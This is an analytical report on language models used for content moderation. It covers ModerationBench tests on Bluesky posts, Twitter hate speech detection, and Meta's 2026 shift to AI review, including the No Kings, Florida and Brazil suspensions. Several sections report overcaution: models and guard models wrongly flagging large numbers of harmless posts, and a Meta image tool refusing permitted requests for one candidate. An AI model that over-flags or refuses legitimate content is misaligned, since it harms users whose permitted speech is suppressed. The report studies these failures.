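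A language model given only the public rules might have left the post up, because they acknowledged that people often call for violence without meaning it. A model given the internal guidance would probably have removed the post, and would have applied the policy correctly in doing so. Meta used to justify its crude rule by saying that human reviewers working at scale could not weigh context, but it has begun to replace them with language models. If the models can weigh context, Meta could give them the criteria that the Board recommended, though someone would have to keep the information about each country up to date.

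Meta restored the cartoon more than a month after the user posted it, after the official "National Day of Hijab and Chastity" that the post anticipated had passed. Following the ruling, Meta told reviewers to allow the slogan in the context of Iran's protests. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Involving a Cartoon Depicting Iran's Supreme Leader* attributes the difficulty to the company's "limited ability to know someone's intent". Meta's *Empowering Political Speech During Protests* reports that the Board later found about 30% more Instagram posts containing the phrase, but no significant change in Facebook's groups and pages. Some of the increase may reflect more people using the slogan.

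### A checklist with its own question about incitement

A model that has to give one verdict on a post may confuse a violent word with a call to violence. Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026), in *xList-Hate*, split the decision into ten yes-or-no questions. Three of them matter most here:

- Question 7 asks whether the text threatens a group or wishes it harm.
- Question 8 asks whether it directly calls on others to attack a group imminently.
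- Question 9 asks whether the speaker seriously endorses the message, as opposed to quoting, reporting or joking.

The model answers each question in a separate run, without access to its other answers, so that a slur in the text can't bias its answers to the other questions. A decision tree, a short chain of if-then rules learned from labelled posts, then turns the ten answers into a verdict on hate speech. Anyone can trace the rules to see which answers led to the verdict.

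Girón and colleagues compared this with asking the same models directly whether a text was hate speech. They measured AUC, the chance that a system scores a random hateful text above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | HateXplain, direct question → checklist | HateCheck, direct question → checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.534 → 0.519 | 0.718 → 0.743 |
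| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.621 → 0.797 | 0.835 → 0.935 |
| Mistral, 24 billion | 0.625 → 0.802 | 0.877 → 0.956 |

The gains are large for all but the smallest model in the table, but they may not all come from splitting the question. The checklist prompts included worked examples and the tree learned from thousands of labelled posts, while the direct question had neither. Models that the researchers trained directly on labelled posts often did as well as the checklist or better, even on unfamiliar data. The checklist is also slow, because every post needs ten runs.

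None of these scores measures how well the models recognise incitement. The data sets label hate speech as a whole, so the results don't show how often the answer to question 8 was right. The tree relied on questions 7, 8 and 9 more than on most of the others, so the answers helped to predict hate speech, but they may still have been wrong.

The worked examples also make question 8 less clear. The question is about direct calls for imminent violence, but one example is a sentence that condones lynching without directly calling for it. The explanation classifies the sentence as incitement because it glorifies the act, which may be defensible but doesn't fit the question.

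Another example is a proposal to kill "every last one of those traitors" who voted for a policy. According to the explanations, this is a death threat, but political affiliation is not a protected category. A checklist built to find hate speech could therefore miss a call to murder political opponents. A platform could avoid this by acting on the answers to questions 7 and 8, whatever the final verdict on hate speech.

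For the post about the matches, a good model would probably answer yes to question 7 and perhaps to question 8. It could only guess at question 9, because nothing in the text shows whether the author is serious. The checklist would let a platform see which answers are uncertain and send the post to someone who knows the area.

### Calls to violence that stay up

Missed incitement can do more damage than a wrongly removed slogan, and it is just as poorly measured. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity*, about Meta and the persecution of the Rohingya in Myanmar, gives many examples that would meet the Article 20 threshold, judging by what human rights bodies had already determined. Those failures were not errors by a generative model either. Wisniak points out that people targeted by missed incitement, particularly women and marginalised groups, may also censor themselves or leave the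 platform.

The newest evidence comes from the Bluesky study by Majumdar and colleagues, which included 1,000 posts that the platform had already moderated. About 111 of them carried the label "threat", which Bluesky leaves to human moderators. Gemini 3.5, GPT-5.6 and two open models each missed only 2% to 4% of the posts in this set that the researchers judged unsafe, or 17 to 33 posts. Even if all the missed posts were threats, each model caught most of the threats.

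This is reassuring about threats that a moderator has already recognised. It doesn't show that the models identified them as threats, because a model that flagged a death threat only as unsafe still got credit. Threats also differ from incitement, which calls on others to act.

Coded calls are probably harder to classify. One post in Zufall and colleagues' data says there are "still too few synagogues on fire". It contains no instruction, but the annotators reasonably labelled it as inciting violence. A model told to look for direct calls might permit the post, while one told to look for violent imagery might remove both the post and a news report about a burning synagogue.

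Moderating too strictly in one place doesn't make up for moderating too leniently in another. OHCHR notes that states often fail to prosecute real incitement while using vague laws against members of minorities. Platforms can fail in the same way, and a total count of removals would not reveal it.

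## Errors on ordinary posts: tests on Bluesky and Twitter

Most of the tests described so far used posts that researchers wrote themselves or chose because they expected them to be difficult. These tests can show what causes a model to make mistakes, but not how often it makes them on an ordinary feed, where few posts come close to breaking a rule. Measuring that requires a large random sample of posts labeled by people, and such samples now exist for Bluesky and Twitter.

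### Four sets of Bluesky posts

The Bluesky sample is part of ModerationBench, a test that Majumdar and colleagues published in September 2026. It has 4,000 posts in four sets of 1,000:

- Random posts, drawn in equal numbers from each month between March and December 2025
- Moderated posts, which Bluesky's own moderation service had already labelled
- Near-moderated posts, which the service had not labelled but which closely resembled posts that it had
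- Safe posts, from the verified accounts of news outlets, universities, governments and other organisations

Two of the researchers judged whether each post was safe or unsafe under Bluesky's rules, and a third settled most of their disagreements. They found 2.7% of the random posts unsafe, 83.7% of the moderated ones, 34.6% of the near-moderated ones and none of those from organisations.

"Unsafe" here includes the pornography, nudity, gore and self-harm that Bluesky labels, as well as hatred and threats. A label doesn't usually remove the post. By default, the platform hides posts labelled as rude or threatening from people's feeds and puts a warning on those labelled intolerant. After a false positive, the post would therefore often stay up, but fewer people would see it.

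The researchers gave each model a post's text and images along with the full policy. This table shows the results on the random posts, and what the same rates would mean for a million posts, 27,000 of them unsafe:

| System | Precision | Recall | Unsafe posts caught | Unsafe posts missed | Permitted posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 18,000 | 9,000 | 15,000 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 17,000 | 10,000 | 21,000 |
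| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 18,000 | 9,000 | 25,000 |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 16,000 | 11,000 | 35,000 |
| Bluesky's own service | 1.00 | 0.12 | 3,000 | 24,000 | 0 |

Nearly half of Gemini's flags and more than two thirds of GPT-5.6's would be wrong. The researchers collected 1.14 billion posts over ten months, about 3.7 million a day. At that volume, Gemini would wrongly flag about 55,000 posts a day.

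These estimates are rough because unsafe posts are rare. The published percentages fit a slightly smaller set of 988 posts, 24 of them unsafe. If so, Gemini caught 16 unsafe posts and wrongly flagged 13 others, while GPT-5.6 caught 14 and wrongly flagged 31. Their recall differs by only two posts, and Gemini's true precision could be anywhere from about 38% to 72%. But GPT-5.6's larger number of wrong flags is unlikely to be due to chance.

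The labels add to the uncertainty. The two labellers at first disagreed about 31 of the random posts, more than they finally judged unsafe. They settled 21 of the disagreements by discussion, and the third researcher decided the rest.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a way to learn more from the same number of labels. A program picks likely violations more often than other posts, with known probabilities, and the estimate corrects for this. But a language model does the labelling, so its errors can distort the result.

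### Why Bluesky's own service missed so much

An overlapping team studied Bluesky's service in more detail. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) reports that it caught 6 of the 27 unsafe posts in a random sample, a recall of 22%. The 12% recall in ModerationBench is consistent with catching 3 of 24, so the service missed most of the unsafe posts in both studies.

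The service's software labels sexual and graphic images within seconds, but human moderators apply the labels "rude", "intolerant" and "threat", typically 8 to 13 days after the post appears. They mostly see posts that someone has reported. All six posts that the service caught had automatic labels, and it missed all 17 that needed a label from a human moderator. So ModerationBench compares models that read every post with a service that doesn't review much of the text until a user reports it.

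The service's perfect precision was also calculated from very few posts. When Singh and colleagues checked 112 posts that Bluesky had labelled "rude", they agreed that only 51% were unsafe.

### How prevalence changes precision

As the earlier example with 1,000 posts showed, precision falls when unsafe posts are rarer. For a model with recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, when a share *p* of posts is unsafe, the general formula is

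precision = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Gemini's recall on the random posts was 0.67, and its false positive rate was about 1.5%. If both rates stayed the same, its precision would be 98% if half of all posts were unsafe, 55% if 2.7% were, and 12% if 0.29% were. Hateful tweets made up 0.29% of the Twitter sample.

In practice, the false positive rate also changes, because some harmless posts are harder to judge than others. These are Gemini's results on all four sets, with the last column calculated from its precision and recall:

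| Set | Unsafe posts | Precision | Harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderated | 83.7% | 0.88 | About 68% |
| Near-moderated | 34.6% | 0.80 | About 12% |
| Random | 2.7% | 0.55 | About 1.5% |
| Organisations | 0% | Undefined | 0% |

Gemini's precision was highest, at 88%, on the set where it flagged two thirds of the harmless posts. That set contained only 163 harmless posts, so even a very high error rate on them hardly affected precision. A developer who tested Gemini only on posts like these would see the high precision and could easily miss how badly it handled borderline cases.

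### Why nobody should test on press offices

When given the full policy, none of the four models in the first table flagged any posts from the verified organisations. These posts contained little to misread, since staff who write for a university, for example, rarely swear at strangers, reclaim slurs or joke about killing someone. The researchers had also excluded posts that quoted other posts and any that Bluesky had labelled. Under the full policy, journalism, education and advocacy are expressly welcome, and these cover much of what such organisations publish.

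Based on this set, a platform would expect no false positives in a million posts, but on an ordinary feed Gemini would produce about 15,000 and GPT-5.6 about 35,000. The set is useful mainly for exposing a very poor model. A model with few false positives may simply be lenient. Hu's example is OLMo-2-7B, which had a low false positive rate but permitted the statement "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools".

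### More detailed rules, fewer flags

Majumdar and colleagues tried four versions of the policy prompt. The shortest contained only the labels and their one-sentence definitions, 242 words in all. Another added Bluesky's community guidelines, which explain the principles behind the rules, a third added detailed instructions on what each label covers, and the fourth added both. The detailed instructions made the most difference, roughly halving the share of random posts that the models flagged and raising F1 by up to 25%.

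The improvement probably came from the exceptions in those instructions. The short definition of "rude" covers crude language and disrespectful comments without a constructive purpose. The detailed version exempts harsh criticism that has some substance and swearing that expresses exasperation or excitement without attacking anyone. The instructions on threats exempt exaggeration and dark humour.

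Fewer flags can also mean more missed violations. In a separate experiment, the researchers replaced the guidelines and detailed instructions with ten typical examples of each label. Gemma 4 then caught 92% of the unsafe random posts, up from 67%, but 31% of the posts it flagged were unsafe, down from 42%. In a million posts, it would catch about 25,000 violations and wrongly flag 55,000 permitted posts, whereas under the full policy it would catch 18,000 and wrongly flag 25,000. It took more than six times as long per post with the examples.

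Detailed rules brought the models' flagging rates closer to the researchers' own, which the researchers take as a good sign. But similar rates don't mean that they flagged the same posts. Gemini flagged about 29 random posts and the researchers flagged 24, with only 16 in common. Gemma 4 gave the same verdict under all four prompts on 95% of random posts. This isn't very reassuring, because the other 5% amounted to about twice the number of unsafe posts.

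The researchers, not Bluesky, wrote most of the detailed instructions. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers took the exceptions for rude, intolerant and threatening posts partly from its transparency report. For images, they had Claude Sonnet turn the documentation of Bluesky's image classifier into policy points. The labellers had written their own rules for cases such as figurative violence and political criticism. Some of the improvement may have come from similarities between the prompt and the labellers' rules, and another platform might see less improvement.

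### Guard models on the same posts

Guard models flagged too much. The researchers tested two of them against general-purpose models from the same developers:

| Model and policy | Random posts flagged | Precision | Recall | Organisations' posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4, its own policy | 11.5% | 0.09 | 0.42 | 15.3% |
| Llama Guard 4, Bluesky's policy | 7.5% | 0.16 | 0.50 | 4.5% |
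| Llama 4, Bluesky's policy | 6.7% | 0.30 | 0.83 | 2.0% |
| Shieldstral, Bluesky's policy | 34.2% | 0.07 | 0.96 | 7.3% |
| Mistral, Bluesky's policy | 9.7% | 0.22 | 0.88 | 1.6% |

When it used its own policy, Llama Guard missed more than half of the unsafe posts in the random sample, and 91% of the posts it flagged were harmless. It flagged posts by organisations even more often than posts by ordinary users, perhaps because news outlets and governments write more about crime and war.

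Shieldstral is a newer guard model designed to accept any policy. It may have flagged so many harmless posts partly because the researchers had to ask it ten separate questions about each post, one per label, and counted the post as flagged if any answer passed the threshold. If each question produced a false alarm 4% of the time, independently of the others, the ten together would flag about a third of harmless posts, which is close to the actual rate. Shieldstral is also much smaller than the Mistral model in the table (3 billion parameters versus 24 billion), so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

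### When both verdicts have a rule behind them

The full policy contains 177 rules. After each model judged a moderated post, the researchers asked it to quote the parts of the policy that supported its verdict. Gemma 4 never cited 50.3% of the rules, and Gemini, GPT-5.6 and Qwen each left about 47% uncited. Many citations were to the definitions of the labels and a few guidelines on safety and respect.

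The missing citations don't show that the models ignored half of the policy. Some rules concern copyright, ban evasion or the sale of weapons, and posts labelled for things like nudity, rudeness and threats give little reason to cite them. The models also chose their quotations after giving their verdicts, so the citations may not reflect how they reached those verdicts. A better test would be to delete the uncited rules from the prompt and see whether any verdicts change.

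The citations are more informative where models disagree. One post said that punching Nazis should be "as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma 4 labelled it a threat and cited the rule against promoting violence. Qwen permitted it as a political opinion and cited the rule that protects provocative debate. Both rules are in the policy, but it doesn't make clear which one should prevail.

Two of the researchers reviewed the cases where these two models had reached different verdicts. For each, they could prefer Gemma 4's verdict, Qwen's, both or neither. The researchers barely agreed with each other (the kappa of 0.27 mentioned earlier). When one model had called a post rude and the other had called it safe, they made the same choice only 40% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen among the four options at random.

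### What the Bluesky test leaves out

The models and the labellers judged every post without seeing its thread. This matters most for insults, because 97% of the posts labelled "rude" that Singh and colleagues checked were replies. Singh and colleagues agreed with Bluesky's labels on 90.9% of posts that started a thread but only 71.5% of replies, and in many cases they noted that they needed more context. Where they disagreed, Bluesky's moderators may have seen the thread and been right.

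The same gap can make a model look better than it is. If a reply is a vicious insult only in context, a labeller who sees it alone may call it safe, and a model that permits it is then scored as correct.

No professional moderators labelled the posts, and Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that experts would have been valuable for political and other subjective categories. The researchers also did not test for bias, so nobody knows whether the wrong flags fell more heavily on speakers of African American English, for example, or on posts that mention a religion. Gemini's thirteen wrong flags would be far too few to tell. Testing for bias on random posts would require a much larger sample or one that deliberately includes more posts from smaller groups.

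### Hate speech on Twitter in eight languages

The Twitter sample is much larger but covers only text. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled 540,000 tweets from a set of 375 million public tweets from a single day in September 2022. Their main results cover Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. A hateful tweet attacked a protected group or incited violence against it. An offensive tweet contained insults or swearing but did not target a protected group, and Twitter's hate speech policy did not forbid it.

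On average, 0.29% of tweets were hateful. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. The other 20% include tweets that users deleted themselves, so Twitter probably removed fewer than that. After adjustment for features of the tweet and its author, hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than neutral ones, while scams were 29 percentage points more likely to.

They then tested whether automatic detection could have done better. Most of the detectors were older classifiers that return a score. Perspective API's "identity attack" score performed best in all eight languages, but no threshold gave it both high precision and high recall in any of them.

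GPT-5.1, which only answered whether a tweet was hateful, had high recall but very low precision. Under its prompt, merely offensive tweets were allowed, but "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group counted as hateful. The labellers used a narrower standard and looked for direct attacks, so some of the model's apparent false positives may come from the prompt.

### Why offensive tweets got the highest scores

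Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, 38% on average were offensive but not hateful. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) help explain this in *HateDay*, an earlier study of the same day's tweets. They point out that offensive and hateful tweets share much of their vocabulary, especially swear words, and that offensive ones are far more common. In every language and country they studied, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones by at least 2.5 to 1, and in Portuguese by 19 to 1.

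When offensive tweets far outnumber hateful ones, even a classifier that distinguishes the two fairly well will make many mistakes. Among 100,000 tweets, for example, 300 might be hateful and 3,000 offensive. If the classifier gives top scores to 40% of the hateful tweets and only 5% of the offensive ones, its top-scoring tweets will include 120 hateful tweets and 150 offensive ones.

Neutral tweets reached the top too. Some quoted hatred without endorsing it, such as one asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". Others were replies that might have been hateful, but the labellers couldn't tell without seeing the tweet they answered.

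*HateDay* also shows that detectors can score much higher on curated tests than on ordinary tweets. It uses average precision, which measures how consistently a system ranks hateful posts above the rest. The detectors averaged 87.2% on HateCheck's test sentences, 40% on academic data sets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Part of this drop occurs because hateful posts are rare among random tweets. A random ranking would score about the same as their prevalence, which was below 2% in every sample of tweets. The detectors did much better than chance, but not nearly well enough to remove tweets by themselves.

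### Ranking posts for human review

A score that is too unreliable to decide a case can still help choose which posts people read first. In the 2026 study, about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. In a million tweets with 2,900 hateful ones, the top 32,000 would contain about 1,450. If a platform removed all 32,000, it would wrongly delete more than 30,000 tweets. A reviewer who read them instead would find one hateful tweet in 22, compared with one in 345 in a random queue.

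Tonneau and colleagues simulated such a system, which ranked tweets for human review by multiplying each tweet's hate score by a measure of its likes, replies and shares in the first ten minutes. Three people reviewed each tweet, and each person read 100 tweets per hour. With the number of moderators that Twitter later reported, the system would prevent about a quarter of all engagement with hateful tweets in the six languages with staffing figures. The benefit was close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

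To prevent 80% of the engagement with hateful tweets across all eight languages, Twitter would need about 21,700 moderators, at a cost of 7.9% of its 2021 revenue. English alone would cost 1.3%, and German about $21 million. Both the English and German sums are well below the maximum fines under the British and German laws the researchers considered. The cost is manageable because two thirds of hateful tweets got no engagement in the first ten minutes, while 11% got 80% of the total.

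On this basis, Tonneau and colleagues argue that platforms should use AI to sort posts and leave the decisions to people. They believe moderation without human review leaves more hatred online and removes more legitimate speech. They attribute the persistence of hate speech to platforms' spending choices rather than technical limits.

The simulation supports the ranking better than it supports the exact savings. It uses engagement in the first ten minutes both to rank the tweets and to measure how much engagement the system prevents, but those interactions happen before a reviewer sees the list. The result holds only if later engagement follows a similar pattern. The simulation also assumes that reviewers recognise every hateful tweet they read, although the study's trained labellers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.50. It doesn't count the harmless tweets that reviewers would remove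 by mistake. But requiring three readers per tweet probably overstates the cost, since many platforms use one.

Ranking tweets by score also doesn't help reviewers find hateful ones that the detector scores too low. Perspective was weakest in Turkish, with an average precision of 2%. *HateDay* estimated that people who reviewed the top-scoring 10% of tweets would find 70% to 90% of the hateful ones in most languages but only 40% in Turkish.

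A yes-or-no verdict like GPT-5.1's can't rank posts, and the 1-to-5 confidence rating in the Bluesky prompt is too coarse to sort tens of thousands of flags. But a platform could send every flagged post to a person. Gemini would flag about 33,000 of every million Bluesky posts. At 100 posts an hour and one reader per post, reviewing those would take 41 people an eight-hour day. Reviewing the flags from all of Bluesky's daily posts would take about 150 people. The reviewers would not see the 9,000 unsafe posts per million that Gemini permitted.

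If people review the flagged posts, a stricter model might be the better choice. Gemma 4 with examples would send reviewers about 80,000 posts per million and miss only about 2,000 unsafe ones. Reviewers would spend time on its 55,000 false positives, but those posts would stay visible unless the reviewers made the same mistake as the model.

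## Meta's replacement of human reviewers with language models in 2026

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, already used AI to sort posts for human reviewers, and in 2026 it began using language models to make many of the decisions. It has published little about how well this works, and the evidence is mostly its own summary figures, employees' accounts in the press and some mistakes that became news.

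### From the announcement to half of all reviews

In March, Meta (2026) announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it planned to introduce "more advanced AI systems" over the next few years, once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), the new tools use large language models, and Meta would rely less on the human moderators it hires through companies such as Accenture.

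The early results Meta listed mostly concerned fraud. Its systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They also found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta gave no results for hate speech, satire or incitement, where the decision depends much more on what the author meant. It claimed that the systems could adapt to slang, code words and "cultural nuance", but gave no figures.

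The co-chairs of the Oversight Board replied within days in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better explanations for users, but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They told Meta to guard against bias and hallucinations and urged it to publish its test results.

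The change went faster than "the next few years" suggests. In May, Meta cut 8,000 jobs, including some in the teams that deal with abuse on its platforms, according to *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, a blog post by the digital rights group APC. By June, language models had replaced people for about half of review requests, and Meta aimed to automate 90% or more in some categories by the end of the year. The Financial Times obtained these figures, and Wallace repeats them in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (2026). The headline of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) applies the 90% to staff instead of review requests.

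The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports, citing the Financial Times, that Meta had used Google's Gemini for moderation but told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The models learn from past decisions by human reviewers. The Financial Times expected AI moderation to save Meta billions of dollars a year, while Meta said its goal was quality.

### What 13% fewer mistakes could mean

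Meta bases its claim about quality on two figures. It says that, on average, the models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations. Meta gave these figures to the Financial Times in June and repeated them in July. In November it gave the same figures as the result of its "latest tests".

Both numbers are relative. A 13% reduction could mean that the share of wrong decisions fell from 10% to 8.7%, or from 2% to 1.74%. Even with a 13% lower error rate, the number of wrongly removed posts would stay about the same if the models removed about 15% more posts, and would rise if they removed more than that.

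The average could also hide a decline in the categories that depend most on context. Here is an invented example in which people and models review the same posts:

| | Mistakes by people | Mistakes by models |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and spam | 800 | 570 |
| Hate speech and incitement | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 870 |

The models make 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more on hate speech and incitement. The overall figure could also hide a decline in Turkish or Amharic if a large improvement in English outweighed it. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but this describes coverage, not accuracy. The early figure of 60% for sexual solicitation is a reason to want results for each category. If it is comparable with the overall 13%, the models must have improved much less in other categories and may have got worse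 in some.

The comparison also depends on which posts Meta used. If human reviewers handled the posts that the models found too difficult, they could make more mistakes than the models even if they were better judges. A fair comparison would give both the same random sample, including posts nobody had reported.

Meta presumably had more experienced staff decide what counted as a mistake, because reviewers judged against their own decisions would have made none. If so, the result depends on how well those experts agreed with each other and on the rules they applied. Under Meta's 2022 internal guidance, for example, a model that removed the "marg bar Khamenei" cartoon would have been marked correct.

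Training on past decisions raises a similar problem. A model can learn the reviewers' habits, including any tendency to misread a dialect or a joke, and still beat the average reviewer by avoiding mistakes caused by fatigue or skipped lines. The 13% figure may well be true, but it is weak evidence of how the model handles the kinds of speech that reviewers themselves often misjudge.

### What employees told the Guardian

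On November 25, the Guardian published accounts from Meta employees who described the change as "a mess". According to Dupré's (2026) summary in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, they said the AI systems often missed nuance, especially outside English, and took down posts that should have stayed up. They also said users had more trouble getting mistakes fixed than before. One employee tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Another said that even people who knew someone at Meta struggled to find anyone who could help with a complicated case.

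Reports differ on the size of the layoffs. Dupré writes that some teams were left with two thirds or half of their former staff, while bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the layoffs reduced some groups *by* half or two thirds.

Meta replied that everyone on its platforms is subject to the same rules and that claims of political enforcement are "baseless". It repeated the 13% and 10% figures and pointed out that users can appeal. Meta was answering an accusation of political bias, but the employees' main complaints were about nuance, languages and the difficulty of appealing. An average across all languages can't show whether the models do worse in some of them.

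The employees' claims are also hard to weigh, because they gave no error rates and may be biased against the models that replaced their colleagues. But they see decisions that outsiders don't, and an insider made similar complaints to the Financial Times months earlier, saying that the models removed or hid harmless content and that there was too little oversight. The employees' account and Meta's could also both be true. In the invented table above, a member of the hate speech team would see mistakes rise by half while the company truthfully announced an improvement.

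Repro Uncensored, a group that records online censorship, counted 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, roughly six times the earlier rate. The increase is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence that language models caused it. The count can rise because more people have heard of the group, and the first half of 2026 includes months before the March announcement. Meta's older tools were also still banning people. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that when the New York Times asked about five banned accounts in July, Meta's spokesman Daniel Roberts said the older tools had made all five decisions.

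### No Kings: a suspension that may have had nothing to do with speech

In October, three political disputes made Meta's moderation a public issue. The first concerned the No Kings Coalition, which organises protests against President Trump. On October 17, during a national day of action to encourage early voting, Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account. Organisers said the account was down for about 90 minutes from about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time, and that its administrators could not log back in for several more hours.

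Meta admitted the error and apologised, but its explanation changed. Wallace reports that Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day he said that network security systems had detected a tool based on Claude, Anthropic's language model, reading profiles and posts. Bloomberg's *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension* (2026) also reports that "reading" activity triggered the suspension. *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally* (Carbonaro, 2026) quotes a statement in which Stone described rapid, sequential requests that "resembled automated bot traffic".

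If this is right, a generative model was involved only as a tool for reading Instagram and didn't judge any posts. Meta's security system would have reacted the same way whatever the coalition had posted.

The coalition replied that the explanation did not "add up". It also said it had received reports that posts about No Kings and early voting were inaccessible or seemed suppressed across Meta's platforms. Those unconfirmed reports deserve a separate answer, because a fault triggered by one account's reading activity would not obviously hide other people's posts. Meta's change of story is a reason for some suspicion, though the company may just have investigated overnight and found that its first guess was wrong.

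Even if the error was innocent, Meta failed to catch it. In a statement on October 20, the Oversight Board (2026) said that the company's mistake-prevention systems should have done so. It asked why the account was not in cross-check, a programme that lets Meta ensure human review before it acts against important civic groups.

In a case from the 2024 US election, Meta misjudged the content of a satirical image of Kamala Harris and Tim Walz. It removed the image, then admitted that the image did not break its rules because it did not depict sexual activity. Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta’s handling of a satirical image* quotes the Board's view that the picture was "instantly recognizable" as satire. No comparable misjudgment has emerged about No Kings.

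### A Senate candidate's page in Florida

Ten days after the No Kings suspension and a week before the election, Meta suspended "Latinos Con Angie", the Instagram page for Latino voters run by the campaign of Angie Nixon, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Florida. The campaign was posting from a rally Nixon was holding in a county with a large Puerto Rican community. *Meta Suspends Angie Nixon's Latino Outreach Instagram Page* (McMorris, 2026) reports that the page came back about an hour later.

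Instagram's notice said that "your account, or activity on it" did not follow the rules on account integrity. It didn't identify a post or an action, so the campaign had nothing specific to contest. McMorris found no public explanation from Meta on October 29, but by November 3 Wallace had reported that Meta blamed an error in its automated systems.

"Automated" could refer to a language model, an older classifier or a security system like the one in the No Kings case. One guess is that a burst of live posts from a rally looked like spam. The 50501 Movement, a protest group, argued that two such suspensions in one month suggested they were not mistakes. That is weak evidence of intent, because a crude system that reacts to sudden activity would also be most likely to suspend political accounts during rallies and protests. The incident shows that Meta wrongly suspended a candidate's page at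 a critical time, but not that any system misread what the campaign had written.

### Brazil: unequal treatment and several kinds of error

The Brazilian dispute was more complicated. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva faced Flávio Bolsonaro in a runoff on October 25. On October 10, Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta's algorithms and AI restrictions favoured Bolsonaro. Savarese (2026), in *Meta denies accusation of anti-Lula political bias in Brazil*, sets out much of Meta's response, which blamed a series of unrelated problems:

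| Problem | Meta's explanation | The system's task |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on Lula's advertising accounts | Strict measures against fraud | Detecting fraud |
| Frozen view counts on Instagram videos | A fault in more than 100 countries | Counting views |
| Trouble making adverts from existing posts | A one-day fault in one tool | Creating adverts |
| An image tool that refused pictures of Lula but not Bolsonaro | A loophole involving first names and candidates' numbers | Generating images |
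| Recommendations of Bolsonaro's channels, which the court had ruled illegal | None in its first response | Recommending channels |

Only the image tool clearly involved a generative model treating the candidates differently. Panho (2026), in *IA da Meta favorece campanha de Flávio Bolsonaro*, reported that the tool made campaign art with Bolsonaro's name and number but blocked Lula's, and that problems remained after Meta said it had fixed them. Meta acknowledged that users could make pictures of Bolsonaro for a day longer than pictures of Lula. A filter meant to block both candidates probably caught only Lula because "Lula" is a famous nickname, while "Flávio" is a common first name. This is more like the refusals to repeat Wikipedia articles than like moderation, because the tool blocked the creation of an image rather than removing a user's post.

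On October 15, the court ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Four days later, it found Meta's first response insufficient and gave the company 24 hours to prove that it had restricted neither candidate. *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally* (Savarese, 2026) reports that Meta then promised that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. *TSE dá 24h para Meta e X explicarem tratamento das candidaturas* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026) reports that on October 23 the court gave Meta and the social network X 24 hours to explain how they had treated the two candidates.

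There is good evidence that the errors hurt Lula's campaign. The Oversight Board concluded that Meta had over-enforced its fraud rules against his advertising accounts. The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported on internal messages in which Meta staff acknowledged that Lula's accounts had faced restrictions that Bolsonaro's had not.

Meta denied any bias. The electoral prosecutor's office argued that the errors varied by candidate, which in its view undermined the technical explanation. But an error can affect one side more than the other without anyone intending it, just as a classifier can flag one dialect more often than another. Bolsonaro's campaign also complained of unfair treatment. Lula won the runoff with 51.8% of the valid votes, and by November 3 the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

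The prosecutor's office also said Meta had not fully explained, as the court required, how its AI tool treats content about each candidate. A full explanation might show whether a language model had judged political posts differently, but the public record so far doesn't show that one did.

### "Future prisoner" becomes "future president"

Lula's campaign also alleged that Meta's automatic translation changed the meaning of comments about his opponent. In an example Wallace gives, "Flávio futuro presidiário!!" ("Flávio, future prisoner!!") became "Flávio future president!!", which turns an insult into an endorsement.

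*Presidiário* (prisoner) looks like *presidente*, and during an election "future president" is a much more likely phrase than "future prisoner". A translation system that relies heavily on what people usually write could therefore choose the wrong word without any preference for Bolsonaro. Someone could test for a preference by translating the same comment with Lula's name in it, along with many other insults and compliments about both men. The complaint would be much stronger if the system made insults to Bolsonaro kinder more often than insults to Lula.

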